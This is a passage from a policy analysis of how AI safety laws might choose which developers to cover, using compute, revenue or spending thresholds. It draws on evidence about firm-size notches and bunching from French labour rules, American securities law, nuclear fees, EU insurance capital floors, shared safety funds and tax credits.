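Some organisations would prefer to select developers by company size rather than training compute. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups and would like them exempt, favours a revenue test. The Carnegie Endowment prefers a spending test. It would keep some rules for individual models and uses, but would often regulate a developer's procedures and activities instead.

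Four hypothetical developers show how the tests differ. A research lab with no products spends $4 billion a year and trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP. A non-profit with no revenue spends $40 million and publishes a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A software company with $600 million in AI revenue spends $100 million on development and trains a model with the same amount of compute as the non-profit's. A start-up with $20 million in revenue spends $60 million, mostly on distillation, and uses 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training.

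| | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | AI revenue above $500 million | Development spending above $1 billion | $25 million as a share of development spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research lab | Covered | Exempt | Covered | 0.6 percent |
| Non-profit | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | 63 percent |
| Software company | Covered | Covered | Exempt | 25 percent |
| Distilling start-up | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | 42 percent |

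Revenue is the easiest of the three measures to check because accountants already audit it, although someone would have to decide how much of a software company's sales come from AI. But it is the worst guide to danger, because a revenue test would never cover the research lab in the table, however powerful the lab's models became.

The spending test has the advantage of limiting the relative burden of a fixed minimum. If every covered developer spends at least T a year on AI development, none can have a relative burden above F/T. With F at $25 million and T at $1 billion, the limit is 2.5 percent. A legislator willing to accept a burden of 10 percent can lower T to $250 million. A revenue test sets no such limit. Under that test, the software company would owe a quarter of its development budget, though it could probably afford this, since $25 million is only about 4 percent of its AI revenue.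 A compute threshold limits the burden only because the training run itself costs money, and that limit loosens every year as chips get cheaper.

The spending test again requires auditors to measure a developer's budget, which a fixed minimum was supposed to make unnecessary. But they only need to know whether the budget is above or below T, so precision matters only for developers near T. A rough look at the accounts is enough for a developer that spends $20 billion, which would still be above T if it hid a fifth of its budget.

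None of the three tests covers the distilling start-up, and thresholds low enough to cover it would also cover a great many harmless companies. If the start-up's model were dangerous, only a test of the model's abilities would reveal it.

Anthropic's combination of compute and either revenue or spending covers the research lab and the software company and exempts the other two. Whether it should exempt the non-profit depends on what the law requires. A duty to spend $25 million a year would probably force the non-profit to close. The Future Society estimates that testing and documentation for a model about the size of the non-profit's would cost less than €1 million. There is a reasonable case for requiring that work, since anyone can download the model.

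## What companies do just below a legal threshold

Suppose a law imposed the $25 million minimum only on developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI development. The medium developer, which spends exactly $1 billion, would be exempt, but if it spent one dollar more, it would have to spend the full $25 million on safety. Economists call this jump a notch, and it gives a company near the threshold a reason to stay just below it.

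### When crossing the line pays

A compute threshold creates the same kind of notch. Suppose the minimum applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and each extra 1 percent of compute above the line is worth $2 million to the developer after it has paid for the chips. For a run x percent over the line,

gain from crossing = $2 million × x − $25 million

| Run the developer would like | Value of the compute above the line | Gain from crossing |
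| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 percent over the line | $10 million | −$15 million |
| 12.5 percent over | $25 million | $0 |
| 30 percent over | $60 million | $35 million |
| Twice the line | $200 million | $175 million |

Exceeding the legal threshold is worthwhile only if a training run goes more than 12.5 percent over it. A developer that would otherwise use 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, does better to cut the run to the threshold of 10²⁶.

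The width of this empty band varies. A developer that already spends $10 million a year on safety would have to add only $15 million, so crossing the threshold pays once its run is 7.5 percent over the line. For a developer with no safety spending, the run has to be 25 percent over if one run means owing the minimum for two years. At the EU's line of 10²⁵ FLOP, 1 percent of a run costs a tenth as much. If it is also worth a tenth as much, or $200,000, crossing doesn't pay for a developer with no safety spending until the run is 125 percent over, even if it owes the minimum for only one year.

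A threshold therefore turns the minimum from a barrier to entry into a barrier to growth. A new developer no longer has to find $25 million a year before it has customers, but it will have to once its models are large enough. The barrier hardly matters to a company growing very fast. If its largest run quadruples every year, it might go from half the threshold to twice the threshold in one step. A company that enlarges its runs by 10 percent at a time would gain only $20 million from its first step over the threshold, so it might stay below for years.

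### How researchers measure bunching

If many firms avoid crossing a legal threshold, an unusual number will sit just below it. Economists call this bunching. The Chinese manufacturers in the research tax programme bunched just above their threshold instead, because crossing it earned them a tax cut. To measure bunching, researchers count the firms in narrow size groups and estimate how many each group would have held without the rule. They make this estimate either by fitting a smooth curve to the groups far from the threshold or by using years when the rule did not apply. The difference between the actual and estimated counts gives the surplus of firms below the threshold and the shortage above it.

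Researchers can also use the surplus to estimate what the rule costs. Suppose the smooth curve predicts four developers for each 1 percent of compute above the line, and researchers find 50 more developers than expected just below it. Without the rule, those 50 would have filled a band 12.5 percent wide above the line, so the developer that cut back the most gave up 12.5 percent to avoid the duty. If each percent is worth $2 million, the duty costs about $25 million.

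This calculation works only if the researchers know what it costs a firm to stay small. If firms can stay below the threshold by underreporting their size, a large surplus of firms just below it may reflect only how easy it is to misreport.

### French firms with 49 employees

French firms that reach 50 employees must take on many duties, including setting up a works council (an elected body that represents staff), a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied the effects using tax records from 1995 to 2007, focusing on about 200,000 manufacturers.

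The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases. In the French records, there are more firms than expected from about 46 employees, a sharp drop at 50 and fewer than expected up to about 59. Firms also tended to stay just below the threshold. About 12 percent of those with 49 employees still had exactly 49 the next year, while only 4 percent of those with 47 employees and 2 percent of those with 52 stayed the same size.

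Garicano and colleagues estimate that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. Nearly all of this is a variable cost, and their estimate of the fixed part is negative. A firm with 50 employees pays about a fifth of one worker's annual wage, plus 2.3 percent of a wage for each additional worker. They suggest that the records firms must keep may make the firms more efficient, which would offset some of the initial cost.

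A $25 million minimum would be entirely a fixed cost. In the model that Garicano and colleagues use, a fixed cost leads to more firms just below the threshold and fewer just above it, but doesn't shrink firms well above it. Their estimate that the French rules cost 3.4 percent of GDP is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a fixed minimum for AI. That loss comes mainly from unemployment, because the rules make every worker at a larger firm more expensive and French wages can't fall far enough to compensate.

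Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, asked whether firms near the threshold also innovate less. They matched patents to 182,347 French firms that had between 10 and 100 employees when first observed. Larger firms were more likely to have a patent, but the share of firms with one dipped among those with just under 50 employees.

Firms near the threshold might differ in other ways, so the researchers also looked at how manufacturers responded when foreign demand for their exports grew. A 10 percent larger market led to about 1.1 percent more patents on average. Patenting rose much less at firms with 45 to 49 employees, as one would expect if they were reluctant to grow.

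Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules reduce innovation across the French economy by 5.7 percent. Most of that loss comes from firms above the threshold, because they model the rules as a permanent 2.6 percent tax on those firms' profits. A flat duty would not have the same effect. Their finding that the rules reduced only minor innovations is more relevant to AI. Firms seem to have still pursued ideas that could make them much larger. Similarly, a developer planning to double its compute would cross the threshold, while one planning to add 5 percent would not.

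However, much of the French bunching may come from firms under-reporting their employees rather than limiting their size. Both studies relied mainly on the number of employees that firms declared on their tax returns. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) recalculated that number from payroll records, using the same definition, and the spike at 49 disappeared.

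Payroll records are hard to falsify because firms pay social security contributions on them and face heavy fines for errors. The headcount on the tax return did not affect the tax bill, and inspectors had little reason to check it. The share of firms that declared too few employees on their tax returns rose from about 50 percent to about 70 percent at the 50-employee threshold. Firms with 50 employees were suddenly more likely to leave out exactly one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, a pattern that honest mistakes would not produce.

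Declaring false numbers also seems to have helped firms avoid works councils. The share of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, jumped from around 25 percent to 60 percent when the *declared* headcount passed 49. The law used a different headcount that was hard to calculate and not public, so unions and employees often knew only the declared one. A longer working paper, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022), also followed firms over time and concluded that the threshold may have only a limited effect on growth.

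Garicano and colleagues doubted that misreporting explained their results, because investment per worker also rose just below the line and firms had no reason to misstate their investment. But a firm that leaves out workers raises its investment per declared worker without investing more. The researchers had a stronger defence in payroll data, which gave similar cost estimates because those estimates depend mainly on there being fewer large firms than expected, rather than on the spike at 49. The payroll headcounts were imperfect, though, and one version left out almost a quarter of jobs.

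Misreporting is a less obvious explanation for the dip in patents. It would add firms that are really larger to the group declaring 49 employees, and larger firms patent more. It could explain the dip only if the firms that misreport are unusually uninventive.

### The $75 million line in American securities law

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of American companies with publicly traded shares to assess their internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of a company's accounts. It also requires an outside auditor to check those controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed both requirements for companies with a "public float", the market value of shares held by outsiders, below $75 million. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted these smaller companies from the auditor's check.

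Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used this threshold to separate the effects of Section 404 from other events affecting companies at the time. He found that complying with Section 404 made reported earnings more cautious but was costly, and on balance lowered the market value of small companies. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, report that an earlier version of Iliev's study found that small companies' audit fees doubled in the first year.

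To see what companies did to stay exempt, Gao and colleagues compared exempt companies with covered ones worth less than $150 million, before the law and from June 2003 to December 2005. After the law, the exempt companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and had fewer shares held by outsiders than expected from the comparison. The SEC measured float on one day a year, at the end of a company's second financial quarter. In that quarter, the exempt companies released more bad news and reported lower earnings, both of which can push down a share price. These effects were weaker for companies further from the threshold.

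The exit rules gave companies another reason to stay below the threshold. Until December 2005, a company whose float had passed $75 million could escape the extra duties only if its float and revenue both stayed below $25 million for two years in a row. A small rise in share price on a single day could therefore subject a company with a float of $74 million to years of those duties.

Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, studied three lines, using the floats that companies reported between 1994 and 2018.

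| Float | Period studied | What companies below the line avoided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $25 million | 1994–2007 | Fuller disclosure of finances, risks and management |
| $75 million | 2003–2007 | Section 404 and faster reporting deadlines |
| $700 million, newly listed companies only | 2012–2018 | Fuller disclosure and the auditor's check |

Companies bunched below all three thresholds while the rules applied, but not in the comparison years when they didn't. The researchers also found no bunching at three other values where no rule changed. This makes it unlikely that a preference for round numbers explains the bunching.

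Ewens and colleagues disagree with Gao and colleagues about how companies stayed small. Ewens and colleagues compared companies just above and just below each threshold. Those below had more debt, but investment and insiders' shareholdings hardly differed. The companies below seem to have paid cash to shareholders and borrowed to replace it, reducing their public float without changing the business.

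They also used that finding to estimate what the rules cost companies. They estimated the float that the last company to bunch would otherwise have chosen, then used an existing estimate of what too much debt costs a company. In that estimate, the cost rises roughly with the square of the distance from the company's preferred float, so a 4 percent cut costs about four times as much as a 2 percent cut.

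The median listed company's compliance costs, added up over future years, equal an estimated 4.1 percent of its market value. The estimate is less certain for companies far from the thresholds, because the researchers extended it to them by using surveys and audit fees to judge how much of the cost was fixed. These costs explain only 7.4 percent of the drop after 2000 in the share of venture-backed companies going public each year. Among 21,066 such companies, removing all the estimated costs would have raised the post-2000 share from 0.95 percent to 1.4 percent.

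*Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* gives reasons to doubt that the burden was large. It reports only modest bunching at $75 million, concentrated between 2003 and 2009, and almost none between 2010 and 2015. An earlier version, *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation* (2016), used about 161,000 yearly observations, so a lack of data probably doesn't explain the decline. Bunching faded just as the exemption became permanent, when companies should have had more reason to stay below the line. Compliance may have become cheaper, since Ewens and colleagues estimate that total costs rose for a few years after the law and then declined.

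### What carries over to AI developers

None of these studies covers AI developers, so they can't show whether any developer has held a model just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, split up a training run or hidden its size. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, warn that developers could avoid compute thresholds by getting more capability from less training compute, but the existence of this loophole doesn't show that any developer has used it.

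Missing compute figures don't prove that developers are avoiding a legal threshold. Epoch AI's database already lacked many of these figures for 2023, before any of the current laws applied, and developers also have commercial reasons to keep them from competitors.

Bunching among AI developers would be hard to detect because there are so few of them. Suppose a smooth curve predicts four models in the band just below the threshold and researchers find seven. Seven or more would appear there by chance about 11 percent of the time. If the curve predicted 400 models and researchers found 700, chance would not be a plausible explanation. Outsiders also often have to estimate a model's compute, and a 15 percent error would move a model across the entire 12.5 percent band.

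The French experience suggests that misreporting may be a bigger problem than developers shrinking their training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. If a law fined a false report $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, a developer could still save $24 million in a year by lying, even if it got caught.

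The closest equivalent to French payroll records may be cloud companies' billing records, which already show how many chip-hours each customer used. Ansari considers these records usable now. But they don't cover chips that a developer owns, and each provider's records leave out what a customer rented elsewhere. Counters built into the chips could fill some of the gaps, but they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

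A developer could also stay below a compute threshold honestly, by training a smaller model. A small cut would cost it little, because frontier training compute is growing so fast that giving up 12.5 percent puts a developer only about a month behind. The first few percent probably cost the least to give up, as with public float. If the loss rises with the square of the cut and reaches $25 million at 12.5 percent, a 5 percent cut costs $4 million instead of the $10 million in the table above. The developer could make up some of the loss through distillation or by letting the model work longer on each problem.

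Staying below the threshold for years would cost a company far more than doing so for one model. After one year, competitors at the frontier would be using four to five times as much compute. A company competing with them might delay crossing the threshold by one model, but only a company with a narrower market could remain below it. Long-term bunching is therefore more likely among slow-growing developers.

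If a law covers only developers that meet all of several tests, a developer can avoid it by staying below whichever threshold is easiest to stay below. Under California's revenue test, a company on track for $505 million in annual revenue could avoid the full duties for a year by moving $5 million of sales from December to January, if its accountants and customers allowed it. That is harder than lowering a share price on one day, and the postponed sales would count towards the next year's total.

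Avoiding a safety law's threshold honestly can still weaken the law. A developer that cuts its training run from 1.05 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁶ FLOP gets nearly the same model, with nearly the same dangers, but no longer has to spend the $25 million minimum on safety.

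## Ways to lighten the burden on smaller developers

A legislator who wants fewer companies to hold back at a threshold can shrink the jump there, or remove it.

### Steps and exempt amounts

Suppose a law requires $25 million of safety spending from every developer with a budget above $250 million. A developer that grows from $249 million to $251 million suddenly owes a tenth of its budget. The law could instead start at $5 million and add another $5 million when the budget passes $400 million, $550 million, $700 million and $850 million. Or it could charge a developer only for what it spends above an exempt amount:

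duty = 10 percent × (B − $250 million)

| Development budget | One jump | Five steps | 10 percent above $250 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 million (small) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $260 million | $25 million | $5 million | $1 million |
| $500 million | $25 million | $10 million | $25 million |
| $1 billion (medium) | $25 million | $25 million | $75 million |
| $20 billion (large) | $25 million | $25 million | $1.975 billion |

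No step takes more than 2 percent of a developer's budget, but steps may reduce avoidance less than expected. In the earlier example of a compute threshold, a developer would cut a training run by up to 12.5 percent to avoid a $25 million duty. If its loss rises with the square of the cut, it would still cut the run by up to 5.6 percent to avoid a $5 million step. Five steps could therefore lead more developers to cut their runs, though each would lose less by doing so.

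With an exempt amount, there is no jump. A developer that spends one dollar more than $250 million owes ten cents, and it owes another ten cents on each dollar after that. The duty therefore slightly discourages growth at every size above the line, instead of strongly discouraging it near the line.

With an exempt amount, the required spending is also no longer fixed. The large developer owes 79 times as much as it would under the $25 million minimum, and the auditor again has to measure budgets. Hiding spending cuts the duty by a larger share than it does under a plain percentage floor. If the medium developer hides a fifth of its budget, its duty falls from $75 million to $55 million, a cut of 27 percent instead of 20 percent. It could also split into four companies that spend $250 million each and owe nothing, unless the law counts affiliates together.

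A legislator can keep the duty mostly fixed by capping it at $25 million. The small developer then owes nothing, and the other two owe $25 million each. The auditor needs accurate budget figures only for developers with budgets between $250 million and $500 million, where the duty is still rising. The amount is still trivial for the large developer.

### Fees for small reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has adopted a schedule of roughly this shape for the annual fees it charges small modular reactors. The fee depends on the combined thermal power, or heat output, of all the small reactors on a site. The formulas are in eCFR's *Annual fees* (2026), part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, which still lists the amounts as "TBD". Putting the 2025 fees for other nuclear facilities into the formulas gives these figures:

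| Thermal power of the site | Annual fee | Fee per megawatt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 megawatts | $96,800 | $9,680 |
| 250 megawatts | $211,400 | $846 |
| 1,000 megawatts | $2.4 million | $2,400 |
| 2,000 megawatts | $5.3 million | $2,660 |
| 4,500 megawatts | $5.3 million | $1,182 |

The fee is flat up to 20 megawatts, rises gradually in two stages up to 2,000, and is flat again up to 4,500. An operator never faces a sudden increase and can't save money by splitting a site among several licences. The minimum fee is $96,800, so the smallest sites still pay by far the most per megawatt. The full fee also keeps rising. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees* puts it at $5.9 million for an ordinary power reactor in fiscal year 2026, up from $5.3 million.

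A schedule like this is easy to enforce for reactors because a reactor's licence states its maximum power, but a developer's budget is much harder to determine.

The NRC also caps fees for small companies that hold licences for radioactive materials. According to eCFR, a non-manufacturing business with average receipts between $555,000 and $8 million pays at most $5,800 a year for each category of licence, and one with lower receipts pays at most $1,100. The business has to certify its size when it pays. A subsidiary of a large company doesn't qualify, according to the NRC's guide for small licensees. These caps recreate the notch on a small scale, since a business whose receipts pass $555,000 can owe $4,700 more.

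When a regulator discounts its fees for small companies, someone else has to cover the shortfall. By law, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from fees, apart from certain excluded costs. Its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) lists among those exclusions $10.4 million for small-company discounts and $19.4 million for a lower hourly rate that Congress granted to applicants with advanced reactor designs. Taxpayers cover both. But if a legislator lowers a small AI developer's required safety spending from $25 million to $5 million, nobody automatically does the other $20 million of safety work.

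### A fixed amount beneath a percentage

European insurance law combines a requirement that grows with the company and an absolute minimum. Under the EU's Solvency II directive, an insurer must hold enough capital of its own to absorb losses. If its capital falls below the Minimum Capital Requirement, its customers face an unacceptable risk. Better Regulation's *Article 248 Minimum Capital Requirement* (2015) gives the rule, which in words is

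minimum capital = the larger of the risk-based amount and the absolute floor

The insurer calculates the risk-based amount from figures such as its premiums and the money it has set aside for claims. This amount must be between 25 and 45 percent of its Solvency Capital Requirement, a larger buffer that reflects all its main risks. EIOPA's *Calculation of the Minimum Capital Requirement*, a page in the European insurance supervisor's rulebook, lists the current floors, and *General Rules on the Taking-Up and Pursuit of Direct Insurance*, an older text of the directive, lists the earlier ones.

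| Type of insurer | Current floor | Previous floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-life, most kinds | €2.7 million | €2.5 million |
| Life, and non-life with liability or credit cover | €4.0 million | €3.7 million |
| Reinsurer (insures other insurers) | €3.9 million | €3.6 million |
| Captive reinsurer (serves its own corporate group) | €1.3 million | €1.2 million |

A small non-life insurer with a Solvency Capital Requirement of €4 million has a risk-based amount of at most €1.8 million, so it must hold the €2.7 million floor instead. For an insurer with a Solvency Capital Requirement of €400 million, the risk-based amount is between €100 million and €180 million, so the floor does not apply. The floor always applies when the Solvency Capital Requirement is below €6 million and never when it is above €10.8 million.

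The EU revises the floors every five years in line with consumer prices. According to EIOPA's *Revision of amounts expressed in euro*, the EU rounds each amount up to the next €100,000 and skips the revision if prices have risen by less than 5 percent. The latest inflation notice listed in a consolidated text from the European Union (2024) is from 2021, so the next revision is due around the end of 2026.

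Indexing to consumer prices works for insurers because the risk-based part of the requirement grows with each insurer, but it would raise a fixed AI minimum far too slowly. An AI law could likewise add a part that grows with the developer by requiring F or a share of the budget, whichever is larger. The table compares two versions of this rule with the earlier illustration, in which adequate safety work costs $5 million plus 2 percent of the budget.

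| Developer | Adequate safety work | $25 million or 2.5 percent | $5 million or 2.5 percent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | $405 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Medium | $25 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| Small | $6 million | $25 million | $5 million |

Adding a percentage above the $25 million minimum keeps the requirement from becoming trivial for the large developer but doesn't help the small one. Lowering the floor to $5 million brings all three duties fairly close to what the work costs. The auditor then has to measure budgets closely only for developers that spend more than $200 million a year, because 2.5 percent of their spending exceeds the floor.

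A fixed minimum is easier for an insurer to meet than it would be for a developer, because the insurer still owns the €2.7 million and can earn a return on it. A developer that spends $5 million on safety has to find another $5 million the next year.

### Insurance that depends on the size of the reactor

American nuclear law sets how much money a reactor operator must have available to compensate victims of an accident. The operator usually buys insurance, so it pays a premium rather than the whole sum. eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* (2026) sets these amounts:

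| Reactor | Required cover |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10 kilowatts of heat | $1 million |
| Above 10 kilowatts, up to 1 megawatt | $1.5 million |
| Above 1 megawatt, up to 10 megawatts, with some exceptions | $2.5 million |
| Most others below 100 megawatts of electricity | $4.5 million to $74 million, by formula |
| Power reactors of 100 megawatts of electricity or more | $500 million, plus membership of an industry pool |

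The formula in the fourth row multiplies $185 by the reactor's thermal power in kilowatts, then by a factor between 1 and 2 that rises with the nearby population. A reactor with a thermal power of 240 megawatts needs $44.4 million of cover in a thinly populated area. Near a large city, the formula would give twice that, but the cap limits the required cover to $74 million.

The required cover rises gradually with reactor size, then jumps by at least $426 million at 100 megawatts of electricity. An operator whose reactor reaches that size must also join the pool, whose members all help pay when an accident at any member's reactor costs more than $500 million. Each reactor's share is at most $158 million per accident, plus a possible surcharge, and its owner pays at most about $25 million of that share in any year.

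The regulation reduces this burden for groups of small reactors. Several reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts each on one site count as a single reactor if their combined capacity is at most 1,300 megawatts. The owner of four 300-megawatt reactors on one site could therefore owe $158 million after an accident instead of $632 million.

An AI law could require insurance instead of spending. If $25 million of cover cost 3 percent a year, a small developer with a $50 million budget would pay $750,000, or 1.5 percent of its budget. The 3 percent rate is only an illustration, and insurers have little history of AI accidents to use in setting prices. Insurance compensates people after they are harmed, and it leads to more safety work only if insurers charge careful developers less. It would also cover little of the damage from a catastrophe far larger than the policy.

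### Ten developers and one fund

Small companies can also share the cost of meeting a safety requirement. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which Congress passed after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled oil off Alaska, requires tanker operators to plan for the worst spill their ships could cause. An operator has to show that enough people and equipment would be available to clean it up, but instead of owning the boats and floating barriers, it can contract with a response organisation that serves many operators, such as the non-profit Marine Spill Response Corporation. The operator is still liable if its ship spills oil.

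Hundreds of ships can share one set of oil spill response boats because spills are rare. AI safety research is even easier to share in one respect, because ten developers can use the same test for biological weapons knowledge at the same time. Other safety work is harder to share, because protecting one company's model files does not protect another's.

Suppose ten small developers, each with a $50 million budget, set up a joint safety fund. The table shows what each would pay if the law let them meet one $25 million minimum together, and what adequate safety work would cost them under the earlier illustration.

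| Arrangement | Cost per developer | Share of budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each meets the $25 million minimum alone | $25 million | 50 percent |
| All ten meet one $25 million minimum together | $2.5 million | 5 percent |
| Adequate work, nothing shared | $6 million | 12 percent |
| Adequate work, half of the fixed cost shared | $3.75 million | 7.5 percent |
| Adequate work, all of the fixed cost shared | $1.5 million | 3 percent |

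The fund cuts each developer's burden by nine tenths, but it also cuts the group's total required spending from $250 million to $25 million. Much of the lost spending would have paid for duplicate work. But if the developers can share only half of the fixed cost, adequate work costs the group $37.5 million, so a joint minimum of $25 million is too low. Legislators could set a higher joint minimum, or let the fund cover testing and research while each member remains responsible for its own security and monitoring.

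An auditor would check one set of accounts instead of ten, but would also need to confirm that each member was small. If the medium developer joined and all 11 members paid equal shares, the medium developer would meet its duty for $2.3 million, or 0.23 percent of its budget. Charging members in proportion to their budgets would raise its share to $16.7 million and lower each small developer's to $830,000, but would require measuring those budgets.

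Without a legal duty, the fund would probably struggle to raise money because of the free-rider problem. Suppose each dollar of its research saves each of the ten developers 20 cents. The group gains $2, but the developer that contributed the dollar gets back only 20 cents, so it would rather let the others pay. A law that makes developers outside the fund spend $25 million on their own gives every small developer a strong reason to join.

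A shared testing fund doesn't make its members careful after they join. A developer that releases a risky model every month might use most of the fund's testing time while paying a tenth of the cost. The fund could charge for each test, although high charges would discourage members from testing.

The fund also brings competitors together, which raises antitrust problems. American courts usually weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harm to competition, rather than condemning it outright. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a venture that has notified the authorities and loses an antitrust lawsuit generally pays only the actual damages, instead of triple. The members would get no such protection if they used the fund's meetings to fix prices.

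If ten small developers met a $25 million safety minimum through a shared fund, each would pay $2.5 million, but they might be tempted to keep others out. A small developer they refused would owe the full $25 million alone, which could ruin it. The law would therefore need to open the fund to every small developer on the same terms. Independent staff could run the tests and keep each member's plans confidential from the others.

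A regulator could run the fund instead. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that developers pay examination fees into a fund that the regulator controls and that pays private examiners. This is meant to make the examiners less dependent on the companies they examine, but a regulator that collects the fees could also charge small developers less. Government staff would do all the examining at first, because the group thinks there is no healthy market for private examiners yet.

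The blueprint would exempt the small developer anyway. It covers only developers that have started or finished training a model using at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. If a $25 million minimum applied to all of these developers, the smallest might have to spend a quarter as much on safety as on training.

### A developer's own past spending as its minimum

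A law could also include a maintenance-of-effort condition, which would require each developer to spend at least as much on safety as it did the year before. If the three developers now each spend 1 percent of their budgets on safety, next year's minimums are $200 million, $10 million and $500,000, and all three start with the same relative burden.

Auditors need safety spending figures for two years but don't need budgets. Steady exaggeration does little harm, because a developer that relabels the same $5 million of engineering as safety spending every year raises both figures equally. Relabelling helps the developer only if the relabelled amount grows.

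Requiring developers to spend at least as much on safety as they did the year before is also unfair, because a developer that has neglected safety has to spend almost nothing, while one that spent generously can't cut back. Companies that expect the law have a reason to spend less in the year that will set their first minimum. Like a fixed minimum, this one falls behind when a company grows quickly.

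*AI Security Tax Incentive*, a 2025 proposal to Congress from Americans for Responsible Innovation, includes a stricter version. Developers would get a 25 percent tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development, but only if they spent more on it than in the previous year. They would also have to publish their findings and a safety policy. The proposal recommends ending the credit after ten years. Eight areas of research would qualify, including fairness and how people work with AI, so the credit would cover a broad range of work.

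Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* gives the example of a developer with $1 billion of income and $40 million of qualifying research. Haykel describes a quarter of that $40 million, or $10 million, as income the developer could exempt from tax. At the 21 percent federal corporate rate, the exemption would save $2.1 million. A credit in the usual sense would save the full $10 million because it comes off the tax bill itself.

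In the example, the rate applies to all of the research spending, not just the increase, which creates another notch. A developer that raises its spending from $39.9 million to $40 million earns the whole $10 million credit for an extra $100,000. If it then spends $40 million every year, it gets no further credit. Alternating between $20 million and $60 million would cost the same on average and earn a $15 million credit every second year. Paying the credit only on the increase would shrink the notch, but alternating would still earn more than steady spending. Setting the baseline at the developer's highest spending of the past several years would discourage alternating, but it would also make developers more cautious about spending heavily in any single year.

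A tax credit is worth little to a company without profits, and many small AI developers have none. Haykel suggests that the government could pay such companies the credit in cash or let them sell it. Under the $25 million minimum, a cash credit would give the small developer $6.25 million and lower its burden from 50 to 37.5 percent of its budget. The small developer would have to spend even more the next year to get the same help. If the large developer raised its safety spending to $720 million, it would collect $180 million for work it might well have done anyway.

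A subsidy only for small developers would cost less, but it would still be expensive. To bring a small developer's burden down to 5 percent of its budget, the government would have to pay $22.5 million of the $25 million the developer must spend on safety each year. For ten such developers, that is $225 million a year, more than 20 times what the NRC's small-company discounts cost. If the law required only the $6 million of work from the earlier illustration, bringing all ten down to 5 percent would cost $35 million a year.

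### Simpler versions of the same task

The EU mostly leaves small firms' duties in place but lets them do some of the work more simply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, widened these allowances, extending many of them to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. That definition stops at 250 employees and the Commission's definition of a small mid-cap at 750, and both also have financial limits.

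| Allowance | Small and medium-sized firms | Small mid-caps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short official form for technical documentation | Yes | Yes |
| Quality management in proportion to the firm's size | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified version of some quality management tasks | Yes, if independent | No |
| Priority in the EU's planned "sandbox", where firms test products under supervision | Yes | Yes |
| Lower maximum fines | Yes | Yes, for most breaches |

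Until July, only independent firms with fewer than ten employees could use the simplified quality management tasks. A firm is independent if it has no partner or linked companies, so a start-up can be excluded if a larger company owns a quarter of it. The fine for breaking most of the rules on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a smaller one. The maximum for a small mid-cap with €150 million in turnover is therefore €4.5 million.

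Only the small developer among the three examples could qualify, since the medium developer's $400 million in revenue is well above the limits. The small developer wouldn't gain much, because the relief on documents and quality management covers high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or medical devices, and not the separate duties for models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Even if it sold a high-risk system, halving Renda and colleagues' estimated cost of quality management would save it at most about €200,000 in the first year, less than half a percent of its budget. The same saving would matter a great deal to a company with ten employees.

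Regulators can easily check whether a firm qualifies for simplified requirements, because the firm only has to prove its size. These requirements must still protect people, and under the regulation, firms must keep the same rigour whatever their size. Simplification can't lighten a spending minimum, because a firm would still have to spend the full $25 million.

Extending the allowances to mid-caps also mostly moves the notch to a larger company size. The European Parliament's *Simplified rules for small "mid-cap" companies* (2026) describes a wider set of proposals that use the same category to avoid notches, or "cliff-edge situations". Members of the Parliament wanted to raise the limit to 1,000 employees. A company that crosses the limit, wherever it is set, still loses its remaining allowances, but by then it is several times the size at which it would previously have lost them.
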